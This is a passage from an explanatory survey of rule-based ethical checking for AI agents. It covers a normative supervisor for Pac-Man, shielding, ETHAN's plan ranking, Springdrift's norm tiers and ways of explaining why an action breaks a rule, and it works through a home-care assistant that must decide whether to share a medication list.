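|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | theorem prover | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Vegan | answer set solver | 1,000 | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Vegetarian | theorem prover | 100 | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian | theorem prover | 1,000 | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
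| Vegetarian | answer set solver | 1,000 | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 |

In the vegetarian game, the answer-set version wins slightly more often when compared with the full run. It appears to win less often only when compared with the preliminary figures. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their player puts not eating ghosts ahead of winning, but the full run shows no drop in wins to explain. The answer-set version ate one blue ghost in 1,000 games and the original ate none. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

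The difference in speed is clearer. In the vegan game, the average running time was 6.7 seconds with the solver and 10.1 seconds with the theorem prover. In the vegetarian game, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8 seconds. Hatschka and colleagues also tried a more complicated set of three norms, one of which allowed the player to eat orange ghosts once it had eaten any ghost. This set took no longer to run than the vegan rule.

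Their program forbids moves towards scared ghosts directly, without first deriving that such a move counts as eating one. A record of the check would therefore show that moving north was forbidden, but not the connection to eating, which only the programmer would know. Hatschka and colleagues suggest adding software that works out which moves would fulfil a norm.

### When the best action is gone

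Neufeld and colleagues also tried to stop the player from eating ghosts by forbidding it to enter the cells with power pellets. The ghosts then never became scared, so the player never ate one, but it won only 13.9 per cent of its games. It could have won without power pellets, since only the ordinary food counts towards a win. Some losses happened because the forbidden cells created new dead ends. Others happened because the player had trained without the rule. When the supervisor removed the player's first choice, its second choice was sometimes to stop, so it stood still until a ghost caught it. In a stricter version that closed off whole regions around the power pellets, including the food in them, the player lost every game.

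The home-care assistant could get stuck in the same way. If its designers had not made asking the patient one of its possible actions, doing nothing would be its best remaining choice, and the daughter would never get an answer. Dennis and Fisher point out that most of the systems they surveyed only veto or rank options that another program proposes. They argue that an ethical reasoner should also be able to suggest other actions. They mention that researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab were working on a robot whose ethical layer could request more options if the first ones were not good enough.

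A filter can also miss obligations to act. In an emergency, R3 requires the assistant to disclose the list to the ambulance crew, but no rule requires a particular way of doing so or forbids doing nothing. Step 5 would therefore leave doing nothing among the possible actions, and the assistant could ignore the crew without failing the check.

A more thorough check would go through the possible actions one at a time, suppose that the assistant takes each one, derive what it counts as, and test whether every obligation is then met. Sending the list to the crew would pass, because R5 counts it as disclosure, and doing nothing would fail. Neufeld uses this kind of test in a program that translates norms into temporal logic. Neufeld also built a second version of the supervisor that can enforce such obligations, although it needs more computing time. In another small game, this version made a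 merchant fulfil a duty to negotiate with attackers, and handing over his goods counted as negotiating.

### Shielding

Shielding is a similar method from research on safe reinforcement learning. Designers write a requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, G means "always", so G(¬danger) requires the agent never to enter a dangerous area. Before the agent starts work, a program uses a simplified model of the environment to calculate how likely each action in each state is to lead to a violation. The shield then blocks the risky actions. Neufeld explains that it can do this before the agent chooses, as a filter, or afterwards, as a veto.

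A shield calculates in advance, so it can look further ahead than the supervisor. The supervisor tests only whether the next move could amount to eating a ghost, so it may let the player walk into a dead end with a scared ghost close behind. A shield could block the first step into the dead end if its model predicts the ghosts' movements well enough. Many shielding methods also come with mathematical guarantees about the probability of a violation. The supervisor has no such guarantee, but it doesn't need a model of how the ghosts, or a patient's relatives, are likely to behave.

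Temporal logic is less suited to expressing norms. Neufeld proves that no formula in this logic can both mean "p is obligatory when q" and be satisfied exactly when the obligation is complied with. If there were such a formula, its negation would mean "p is not obligatory when q". That is a permission, which nothing can violate, so every course of events complies with it. A course of events that fulfils the obligation would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

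A formula can still describe which courses of events comply. For the daughter, R1 and R2 together become:

```
G(¬consent(daughter) → ¬disclose(daughter))
```

The exception is now part of the condition, and the two original rules have disappeared. Neufeld wrote a program that produces such formulas automatically. It goes through every combination of true and false basic statements, uses the theorem prover to find the combinations that violate a norm, and writes a formula that excludes them. Twenty statements have more than a million combinations, but the program needs to run only once, before training. The supervisor runs a much shorter check at every step.

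This affects how much work it takes to change a rule. If the nurse amends R2 so that consent expires after a year, the supervisor can use the new version at its next check. For a shield, the designers would have to produce a new formula and repeat the advance calculation. If only the facts change, as when the patient withdraws her consent, either system can respond immediately, as long as the shield's model already includes consent.

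R4 is harder to express because a course of events either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a single formula cannot rank a reported unauthorised disclosure above a hidden one and below none at all. A formula that requires full compliance rules out every unauthorised disclosure, so R4 never comes into force and deleting it would make no difference. If the formula also accepts disclosures that the assistant reports to the patient, R1 becomes optional, as it would if R4 were an exception. Neufeld proves both results for pairs of rules like R1 and R4.

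The formulas in Neufeld's comparison also describe states rather than actions. Neufeld's example is a duty to sound the horn when an oncoming driver swerves into one's lane. A formula might describe this as a change from "swerving" to "not swerving", but the duty would then count as met if the driver corrected his course unprompted, and as unmet if he ignored the horn. Similarly, if R4 required a change from "the patient does not know" to "the patient knows", the assistant would count as having complied when the daughter told the patient.

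Temporal logic is better for duties with deadlines. Neufeld worked out by hand how agents would behave under the formulas, without running a shield, so the comparison covers what each method can express, not how well it performs.

### Beyond a small game

Even a different maze can change the results. In the one-ghost game, the player won about a third fewer games with the supervisor, but the supervisor made almost no difference in the larger maze. Neufeld suggests this is because the small maze has few safe places, which gives the player more chances to make a fatal move. Results that vary this much between two versions of Pac-Man are a poor basis for predicting how much a checker would hinder a care robot.

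In the game, the supervisor also had exact positions, at most five moves to check, and small norm bases. In a home, it would have less reliable facts and more norms. Neufeld and colleagues expect computing time to become a greater problem in larger environments and recommend their approach mainly where transparency matters more than speed.

An assistant that writes emails could not complete step 1, because the number of messages it could send is unlimited. Its designers would have to use a veto and check each draft. NOMOS checks a customer-service agent's tool calls in this way, and its results suggest that a check doesn't have to make an agent less useful in more realistic work either. But that test used only 15 compiled rules, so it doesn't show how well a checker would work with the hundreds of norms in a hospital's policies.

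## When every option breaks a rule

The supervisor's filter is useful only when it leaves the agent at least one action to choose. Neufeld and colleagues define a set of compliant actions as a non-empty set of available actions that violates no norm and contains no contradictions. Sometimes no such set exists, and the agent then violates a norm whatever it does, because doing nothing also counts as an action.

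The home-care assistant is in this position when it can reach an ambulance crew only through a group chat that relatives also read. Suppose there are five relatives, none on the care team, and the patient hasn't consented. Posting the medication list breaks R1 once for each relative, and staying silent breaks R3, which outranks R1 only for the crew.

### The two traps in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues prove that only two kinds of position in the vegan game can force the player to break the rule. The supervisor also forbids stopping when a scared ghost could step onto the player's cell.

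The proof divides cases by the number of exits from the player's cell. A dead end has one exit, so a single scared ghost can make both leaving and stopping forbidden. A corridor or corner has two exits, so closing it off takes two ghosts, one on each side. Two ghosts cannot block three or more exits, assuming that each ghost blocks only one, which is true in narrow corridors. In the supervisor's records, nearly all the violations happened between two ghosts. The dead-end case occurred once in 2,000 games.

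### Counting rules

When no compliant move is left, the supervisor scores every available move. For each one, it assumes the move is obligatory, reruns the theorem prover, and checks which rules were applied and which were defeated. A rule that forbids the move counts as defeated. The score is the number of rules applied minus the number defeated, ignoring rules whose conditions don't hold. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring moves to the player, which chooses among them by its usual standard.

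Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas. His principle of economy is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

In one position from the records, the player could move east, move west or stop. One scared ghost was directly to the east, which ruled out both moving east and stopping. The other was just around the corner to the northwest, which ruled out moving west. The table counts only the rules that forbid a move, since the others add the same amount to every score. Its last column shows what would change if the second ghost were directly to the west, where it would also rule out stopping.

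| Move | Second ghost around the corner | Second ghost directly to the west |
|---|---|---|
| East | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| West | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Stop | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

As long as the same rules apply to every option, the option with the fewest violations scores best. In the recorded position, the three moves tie. With a ghost on each side, stopping breaks two prohibitions and is eliminated. Scoring the moves took 45.6 milliseconds on average, about forty times as long as an ordinary check.

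Counting works well enough in Pac-Man because every eaten ghost is equally bad, but it gives a terrible answer in the group chat. Staying silent violates one rule and respects five, so it scores 4, while posting the list violates five and respects one, so it scores −4. The assistant would stay silent because the patient has a large family, and the crew might give her a dangerous combination of drugs.

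### Ranking plans by the gravest violation

Agents written in ETHAN, a language for programming the control of unmanned aircraft, compare plans by how serious their ethical violations are, then by how many there are. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed the language, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, for situations that an aircraft's ordinary plans don't cover. If a plan fails or none applies, the agent gets new ones from a separate planner, which lists the ethical concerns each plan puts at risk. The agent then compares the plans using a ranking of those concerns for the current phase of flight.

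In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis explains how the agent compares any two plans. It sets aside the concerns that both would violate, then prefers the plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious. The number of violations matters only if the worst ones are equally serious.

In one test case, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a staff member has strayed into the area to the right. The table ranks the concerns from 1 (least serious) to 4.

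| Route | Concerns at risk | Number | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | 2 | 2 |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), people (3) | 2 | 3 |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft (4) | 1 | 4 |

ETHAN turns left. An agent that counted violations would continue straight on into the manned aircraft, since that route has only one.

For the group chat, a designer could rank R3 above R1, and the assistant would then post the list. It would do the same if 500 strangers were reading the chat, because no number of less serious violations can outweigh a more serious one. ETHAN also doesn't account for the degree of a violation. A scratched wing and a destroyed aircraft both count as damage to the aircraft, so a designer who wants to distinguish them has to write two separate concerns.

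### What model checking showed about ETHAN

When the ranking is explicit, engineers can prove that the agent follows it. They use model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a model of the agent and tests whether a stated property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* to show that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

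Dennis describes three versions of the test. The first used unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns, the second kept the plans fixed and varied which were available, and the third varied whether the plans succeeded. In an emergency landing, for example, the aircraft could choose between an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. Model checking confirmed that the aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was unavailable. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Alan Winfield proved something similar for a robot near a person and a hole. If the robot selects an action that it predicts will end with the person falling in, it predicts the same outcome for every other action.

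These proofs depend on the agent's beliefs and on the ranking. If the planner overlooks the staff member to the right of the runway, the agent can choose the wrong route and still satisfy the proven property. The ranking can also be wrong. The program printed in the 2013 paper numbers the four runway concerns in the opposite order from the text. If an engineer read those numbers by the text's convention, the resulting aircraft would hit the manned aircraft while correctly following its ranking. Checking particular scenarios, such as the landing, would be a better way to find that mistake.

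Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that asking people to approve the rules is not enough either. In their example, a simulated smart home follows the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. In a fire at night, people could see their way out only if the house turned on the lights. Using electricity was therefore a bad means to a good end, so the house did not evacuate them.

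Each part of that model looks reasonable, and many people would probably have approved it. The designers couldn't agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of having the lights on, which would remove it from the chain of causes leading to the evacuation.

### Fixed tiers in Springdrift

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for running language-model agents over weeks or months. The system ranks norms by subject in 14 tiers and uses the same ranking everywhere. Ethical norms come first, followed by legal ones, and physical safety is further down, above professional ethics and etiquette. When a request conflicts with one of the agent's commitments, the higher tier prevails. If both are in the same tier, a requirement prevails over a recommendation. Eight further rules turn the results into a decision to allow, revise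 or block the action.

With fixed tiers, one major norm still outranks any number of minor norms, but the tiers have to suit the case. A designer could easily file R1 under law, because confidentiality is usually a legal duty, and R3 under physical safety. R1 would then outrank R3, and the assistant would probably withhold the list from the crew even if only one relative were reading the chat. If the designer filed R3 under ethics instead, R3 would outrank R1. The outcome therefore depends on R3's label, which the designer may have chosen without considering ambulance calls.

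Springdrift also judges a single proposed action without comparing it with the alternatives. If it blocks the message to the chat, it notifies the human operator, but nothing checks whether staying silent would be worse than sending the message.

Small violations can still add up, because a language model scores each action before the tiers apply. It multiplies the importance of each problem by its severity, adds the results and divides by the highest possible total. In Brady's example, an email contains internal web addresses and technical terms, has the wrong tone and doesn't suit its recipient. The email scores 0.51, just above the limit of 0.50 for blocking emails, although none of the four problems contributes more than 0.16.

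A single problem of the greatest importance and severity would score only 25/125, or 0.20. That is below the 0.30 threshold for checking the tiers, so the email would pass unless a separate filter caught it. Springdrift has such filters for passwords and some other sensitive content. Without them, the scoring stage would have the same fault as the supervisor's count, because several moderate problems count for more than one serious one.

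Brady tested the tier system on all 7,056 pairs of possible norms. It always gave a result, and strengthening a norm never weakened its position. As Brady acknowledges, this tests the system's formal behaviour and doesn't measure how safe it is in use. The two worked examples also seem to apply one of the rules differently. In both, a legal commitment outranks the request, but Springdrift blocks a request to send an unreviewed report and allows one for harmless research. Brady explains that the rule applies only when a request overrides a legal commitment, but the request to send the report didn't override one either.

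### Adding a duty for the moment of violation

A contrary-to-duty rule can separate options that would otherwise be equally bad. Neufeld and colleagues added one to the vegan game, requiring the player to be standing still if it eats a ghost. They modelled it on a well-known puzzle in which Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently.

They then returned to the recorded position with one ghost to the east and another around the corner. Moving east or west now breaks both the ban on eating ghosts and the duty to stand still. Stopping breaks only the ban, so the supervisor now recommends only stopping. It still records a violation, since the new rule doesn't make eating a ghost acceptable. This single worked case shows that the mechanism can change a recommendation, but not how often it would.

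ETHAN has no rules of this kind. All its concerns apply from the start. In the group chat, R4 would require the assistant to tell the patient the same day that her relatives had seen the list.

A designer can check that such a duty takes effect by forcing the violation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that ought to reach a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground, it ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6 so that it can try again. The researchers made the agent move north and verified that the second obligation held from there.

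### Permitted moves that end in a violation

All these methods start only once every option breaks a rule, but the mistake may have come several moves earlier. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it can permit each step into a corridor until scared ghosts block both ends.

The player can eat a ghost even after choosing a move that broke no rule. This happened in the early vegetarian test when the player and the blue ghost reached a power pellet at the same time. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to a person who commits to an action they believe is ethical, then finds that the circumstances have changed.

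They added a rule against entering the area near a hazard when a ghost is close to it. In 100 games with this rule, the player ate no blue ghosts, but it won 87 games instead of 94. In the later run of 1,000 games, a better-trained player won 90.1 per cent with the rule and 89.3 per cent without it, and ate no blue ghosts in either case. The extra training had apparently already kept it away from the dangerous positions. The rule did not measurably lower the win rate in that run, and it could still prevent a rare accident.

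Broader precautions hurt the player's performance much more. With the permanent ban on power-pellet cells, the player won only 13.9 per cent of its games, and its average score fell from about 1,210 to 28. Under the over-cautious rules, which closed whole regions, it won no games and averaged −175. The successful precaution applied only when a ghost was nearby. For the home-care assistant, a ban on opening the medication list would prevent every accidental disclosure, but the assistant could no longer remind the patient to take her tablets. A rule to check who is reading the chat before posting would restrict the assistant far less.

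### A permission that follows a violation

Some rule changes make a violation more attractive. In the "all-or-nothing" version of the game, the player had to avoid eating ghosts until it ate one. A defeater lifted the ban as soon as the supervisor recorded a violation. Over 1,000 games, the player ate 97 ghosts, of which 55 were violations and 42 were permitted.

Another version allowed the player to eat more ghosts only if they were the same colour as one it had already eaten. The player committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts, so it used this permission 11 times.

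Under the ordinary vegan rule, the player ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that the permission also increased the number of first violations. They suggest that the extra points for permitted ghosts affected what the player learned, so it got into more positions where it couldn't avoid eating one. This is plausible, and designers should take it seriously. But the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be chance, and the researchers didn't test their explanation separately.

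They also recommend connecting the rules to the learning process, for example by withholding points for anything that results from a violation. A home-care designer might be tempted to add a similar permission, under which the assistant may send the daughter later versions of the list once she has seen it. If the assistant also learned from how quickly it settled requests, one leak would make its work easier from then on. R4 does not have this effect because it adds a task after a leak and leaves R1 in force.

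### Planning ahead

Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Governatori and Rotolo that an agent can sometimes comply with its norms only by preventing a situation from arising. The agent then has to change its plans early, possibly giving up a goal. The supervisor cannot plan ahead in this way, and its designers say a mechanism for doing so would be desirable.

For Pac-Man, such a mechanism could treat the two traps as positions to avoid. Before each move, it would work out where the ghosts might go next and whether the player could still escape. The ghosts move at random, so the result would be a probability, and someone would have to decide how much risk justifies a detour. If any risk at all justified one, the player might end up as helpless as it was under the over-cautious rules.

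Parts of this already exist. ETHAN compares whole routes, although it relies on the planner to list their consequences. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extend ethical principles from single actions to complete plans and study how much computation it takes to judge a plan. Alcaraz describes a later agent by Neufeld that learns to estimate both the reward from each action and the violations it will lead to.

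The home-care assistant would have an easier job than Pac-Man because it doesn't have to predict anyone's movements. It could work out in advance that it would have only the group chat in an emergency. It could then ask the nurse for a direct line to the ambulance service, or ask the patient whether her relatives may see the list if she falls ill. Either would let it give the crew the list without breaking a rule.

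## Explaining a violation

When the assistant refuses to email the medication list, the daughter will want to know why, and so may a nurse who reviews the case afterwards. A complete explanation has five parts:

1. the rule that the action would break
2. the facts that make the rule apply
3. the constitutive norm that connects the action to the rule
4. the reason each exception fails
5. the smallest change that would make the action compliant

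People who object to the verdict can use the first four parts to find exactly what they disagree with. If the staff records are out of date, a clerk can correct them. A nurse who thinks a list of vitamins shouldn't count as medical information disagrees with R5. A patient who remembers signing a consent form will see that it never reached the records. The fifth part is for people who accept the verdict and want to know what to do next.

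### The email to the daughter

Sorted into the five parts, the derivation trace for the email looks like this:

```
Query:    may the assistant do send(daughter)?
Verdict:  no, O¬send(daughter) is provable

Rule broken      R1(daughter)   applied: O¬disclose(daughter)
Facts            tuesday.pdf is the medication list
                 outside(daughter)
Link             R5b(daughter)  applied: O¬send(daughter)
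Exceptions       R2(daughter)   discarded: no consent(daughter)
                 R3             discarded: no emergency,
                                and covers disclose(crew) only
Smallest change  add consent(daughter): R2 blocks R1,
                 R5b no longer applies, ban lifted
```

In plain sentences, this becomes: "Sending the medication list to the daughter would break R1, which forbids disclosing the patient's medical information. She is not on the care team, and sending the list to anyone outside it counts as disclosure. The records contain no consent from the patient, and the emergency rule covers only the ambulance crew. If the patient consents, the assistant may send the list."

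The checker gets the first four parts from a single run. To get the fifth, it has to change a fact and run again, because the change can lift one ban and trigger another.

The explanation covers R3 because the daughter might ask about emergencies, although the reasoner doesn't need R3 to reach this verdict. Saying "there is no emergency" would be true but misleading, since it suggests that she would get the list in an emergency.

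An explanation can also reveal too much. If the patient had refused consent, telling the daughter so could start a family quarrel, and R5 wouldn't block that message because it doesn't contain the list. The designers could have the assistant show the nurse the full trace and tell the daughter only that it needs her mother's consent.

### Justification trees

One way to produce a trace is to work backwards from a query. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) does this with a system called s(CASP), which finds a rule that would answer the query and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions in turn. The successful path through this search, called a justification tree, is the explanation.

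A simplified version of R1, R2 and R5 for s(CASP) could be:

```
forbidden(disclose(X)) :- not consent(X).
forbidden(send(X))     :- outside(X), forbidden(disclose(X)).
outside(daughter).
```

For the query `forbidden(send(daughter))`, the tree would look roughly like this, with the reasons for each line indented below it:

```
forbidden(send(daughter)) :-
    outside(daughter),
    forbidden(disclose(daughter)) :-
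        not consent(daughter).
```

Programmers can attach a sentence pattern, such as "X is not on the care team", to each kind of statement, and s(CASP) then prints the tree in English.

Most answer set solvers make violations harder to explain because they compute whole answer sets, including parts irrelevant to the question. In one example, Bob spends each day either at the opera or at home, and he stays at home on Monday. The solver clingo returns 64 answer sets, one for each way of spending the other six days. s(CASP) returns a single answer, that Bob can go to the opera on any day except Monday. An explanation tool built for clingo took ten times as long as s(CASP) because it had to process every answer set.

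The most useful feature of s(CASP) for a norm base is that it can explain why something is *not* the case, since an exception usually fails because a condition is missing. For each rule, s(CASP) generates a second rule that states how the first can fail. Arias and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that advises eye patients. It recommends an implanted lens for Peter, who is short-sighted, and the tree shows why it rejected the alternatives, so a doctor can check each reason. Glasses are impractical because he likes sports, contact lenses are unsuitable because he is afraid to touch his eyes, and he can't afford laser surgery because he is a student without rich parents.

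A second reason against surgery is that the program has already selected corrective lenses. The tree omits this reason because one is enough. Explaining everything irrelevant to the query can make the number of justifications grow exponentially, so it helps to keep explanations short. But someone who wants to change a verdict may need to know every reason for it.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

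*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that gives both sufficient and necessary reasons why a robot's plan is impermissible under a given ethical principle. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that makes the plan impermissible by itself. Suppose a plan has three actions, two of them bad, and the principle rules out bad actions. Each bad action is then a sufficient reason. Dropping only one of them would not make the plan permissible, so the system also computes the necessary reason, a minimal set that contains at least one member of every sufficient reason. In this example, it contains both bad actions.

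The email to the daughter is a violation for one sufficient reason, made up of two facts: she is outside the care team, and the patient has not consented. Changing either fact would remove the violation, so getting the patient's consent and adding the daughter to the care team are equally small changes. If the assistant were emailing both the daughter and a neighbour, there would be two sufficient reasons, one for each recipient. A care worker who got consent only for the daughter would then be refused again because of the neighbour.

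Designers have to specify which changes the assistant may suggest and who may make them, because counting facts does not settle which change to suggest. Adding the daughter to the care team just to get an email through would defeat the purpose of R1, whereas the patient has the right to give consent.

A minimal explanation can also be unstable. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) calls an explanation stable if it still supports its conclusion after someone adds arguments. In its example, a company has a credit licence but is insolvent. The argument against its credit activity is stable, but the argument for it is not. Similarly, R1 is a good explanation for withholding the list from an ambulance crew only until somebody mentions the emergency and R3.

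Checking whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. A program can compute a verdict in defeasible deontic logic in linear time, so checking that an explanation is stable can be much harder than reaching the verdict.

### Why this and not that

People often ask why an agent did one thing instead of another, which is called a contrastive question. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that answers such questions by referring to norms. In its example, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. One rule requires the robot to leave the shop with everything the person wants. A stronger rule forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't bought, so it buys only the glasses.

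The system first checks the premise of the question. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the system answers that the robot bought the glasses. Next, it looks for an alternative course of action that fits the question. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy everything, the system finds none and answers that this was impossible. If there is an alternative, the system compares the rules each course of action breaks. For example, the robot could have left with both items, but only by stealing one, which is worse than leaving without the watch.

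When asked "Why did you buy the glasses?", the robot gives the more surprising answer that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, since buying the watch would have been just as good. An explanation that cited only the rule about getting what the person wants would not have shown that the rules left this choice open.

Krarup and colleagues' system answers contrastive questions by making a new plan. The user names an alternative, and the planner looks for a plan that includes it and satisfies the chosen principle. If none exists, the planner makes a plan without the principle, and the system explains what is wrong with that plan.

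One example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless a conductor pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. Under a do-no-harm principle, the system explains that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes a death. If the conductor then asks again under utilitarianism, which judges a plan by its outcome, the system approves pulling the lever.

This helps people explore what different principles imply, but in a home-care assistant, it would be a loophole if the daughter could repeat her request under one principle after another until she got the list. The sample answer is also lopsided, because it applies the do-no-harm principle to refraining and utilitarianism to pulling. The conductor never learns from it that refraining is impermissible under utilitarianism.

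### Arguments from several parties

The family, the hospital and the assistant's manufacturer may all have their own norms. Formal argumentation can handle conflicts between these norms by treating reasons as arguments and recording which ones attack which. In the simplest form, a program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats the process with those that remain. An argument that is attacked can therefore still be accepted if the program rejects its attackers.

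Alcaraz describes an advisor of this kind called Jiminy, after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. Jiminy contains a model of each party, known as an avatar, because an agent often has no time to consult the people themselves. It works out which actions the agent may take in up to three steps:

1. It compares the parties' arguments, which may already resolve the dilemma.
2. If they don't, it combines the parties' norms and knowledge.
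3. If that also fails, it uses rules about which party takes precedence in which context.

The second step can produce conclusions that no party could reach alone. Suppose the family's avatar records that the daughter collects her mother's prescriptions, and the hospital's avatar has a rule that anyone who collects prescriptions counts as part of the care team. Together, the fact and the rule imply that the assistant may send the daughter the list. A simple vote would not produce this conclusion. Alcaraz similarly objects that, under voting, a party with a relevant argument could not use it to change the others' positions.

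Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, adapts Jiminy, which selects permissible actions before the agent acts, to evaluate the state the agent has already reached. Its judge takes each norm separately and has the avatars debate whether the situation creates an exception. It leaves conflicts between norms to the agent's learning process.

In one example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. A norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar attacks the norm by claiming an exception for taxis, which it would withdraw if the taxi were out of service. The law enforcement avatar attacks the exception because a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces. Nothing attacks that argument, so the exception fails, the norm stands, and the judge records a violation.

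Such a debate shows why an exception failed and whose argument defeated it. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) defines an explanation as the norms and principles behind the accepted argument and the argument that defends it, together with the ranking of these principles. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) simplifies a tree of arguments for readers who think in terms of rules, flattening it into pairs of statements in which one supports or attacks the other.

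If two arguments in π-NoCCHIO attack each other, a ranking of the parties can determine which one prevails. If the norm's status is still undecided, the judge treats the norm as defeated and records no violation. That is a questionable default for confidentiality, since an unresolved dispute between the family and the hospital would favour sending the list.

After training, operators can remove the avatars to keep the parties' information private. Alcaraz suggests reconnecting them after an accident to give investigators hints about what led to it. The avatars' debate would show which norms they treat as applicable, but not how the deployed agent chose its action, because the agent acted without input from the avatars.

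### Black boxes and violation reports

Investigators can reconstruct a decision only if somebody recorded the circumstances. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore include an "ethical black box" in their robot design. Winfield and Jirotka proposed this device as a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The box stores sensor data and the control processes that acted on the data. Bremner and colleagues want outsiders to be able to examine these records, and they note that companies whose partly autonomous vehicles have recorders have so far let only their own experts see the data.

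Sensor data alone would show that the assistant received an address and a file, but not why it considered the email acceptable. Bremner and colleagues argue that people must be able to follow the reasoning from the data to the decision. They therefore write the robot's ethical reasoning as explicit rules about its beliefs and goals, and log that reasoning as it runs. If the assistant wrongly emailed the list, such a log could show whether it had a false belief about the care team or followed a bad rule.

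Neufeld and colleagues built a normative supervisor for Pac-Man that stores a violation report whenever no compliant move is left. The report lists the available moves and the positions of the player and the ghosts. This is enough information to recreate the situation and test how a new rule would change the supervisor's advice.

In one case, Neufeld and colleagues saw from the records how the player had eaten a blue ghost at a power pellet without breaking any rule, so they added a rule against going near a hazard when a ghost is close. They wrote it as a ban on "entering danger", with constitutive norms that specify which cells are dangerous and which moves count as entering them.

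A file of violations alone would not have included this case. The supervisor can also log everything the reasoner concludes, including its verdicts on permitted moves. The home-care assistant needs a similar log, because only by looking at what the checker allowed can the nurse find a gap in the rules, such as the one about reading the list aloud.

### What user studies have found

Costantini (2020) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that logic-based agents are almost explainable by design because logical proofs are easy to turn into ordinary language. An experiment by Kasenberg and colleagues suggests that the translation needs more care than Costantini implies.

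They recruited 90 people online and analysed the responses of 89. Participants read five dialogues with the shopping robot in one of three versions. The full version contained the answers described above. The literal version had the same content but inserted the robot's formulas almost unchanged, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". In the vague version, the robot said little more than that the alternative would have broken more important rules. Participants rated each dialogue on three five-point scales.

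The full version did best on all three ratings. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good. Researchers usually require a value below .05 to call a difference statistically significant.

| Rating | Full vs. literal | Full vs. vague |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | < .001 | < .001 |
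| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | < .001 | .001 |
| Trust that the robot obeys norms in a principled way | .004 | .060 |

Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that their explanations improved trust compared with both alternatives, but the difference from the vague version was not statistically significant. The participants also rated their own understanding, which they may have misjudged.

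Krarup and colleagues used a better test of understanding: they asked people to predict the robot's judgement in a new case. They recruited 300 people and analysed responses from 245, excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than 30. Participants read the robot's verdict on the trolley problem, with an explanation based on one of three principles: avoiding inherently bad actions, achieving the best outcome, or not causing harm. Some explanations also covered the alternative action. Participants then predicted whether the robot would approve of pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley and save five people.

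People who had read the outcome-based explanation were more likely to expect the robot to approve of pushing. They could not have inferred this from the verdict alone, because the robot also approved of pulling the lever under the principle about inherently bad actions. Covering the alternative action in the explanation made no significant difference. Krarup and colleagues suggest that readers may make the comparison themselves.

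This is good evidence that people can apply a short explanation to a new case. But the study had no group without an explanation, and each principle fitted into one sentence. Neither experiment used a norm base with exceptions like R2 or tested people with a personal stake in the verdict. So there is little evidence on how well a patient's daughter would understand an explanation of why she can't have the list.

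Future studies should also avoid treating trust as a measure of understanding, since people might trust a confidently worded explanation that confuses them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses separate questions for trust and understanding, plus a question in each of six scenarios about whether participants prefer a full or a contrastive explanation.

### Faithful, understandable and morally sound

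An explanation is faithful if it reports the steps that produced the verdict. Readers understand it if they can work out what the agent would do in a similar case. It gives a good moral reason if the considerations it cites justify the verdict. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others, as when the patient asks for her own medication list:

```
R1(patient)    applied: O¬disclose(patient)
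R2(patient)    discarded: no consent(patient)
R5b(patient)   applied: outside(patient), O¬send(patient)
```

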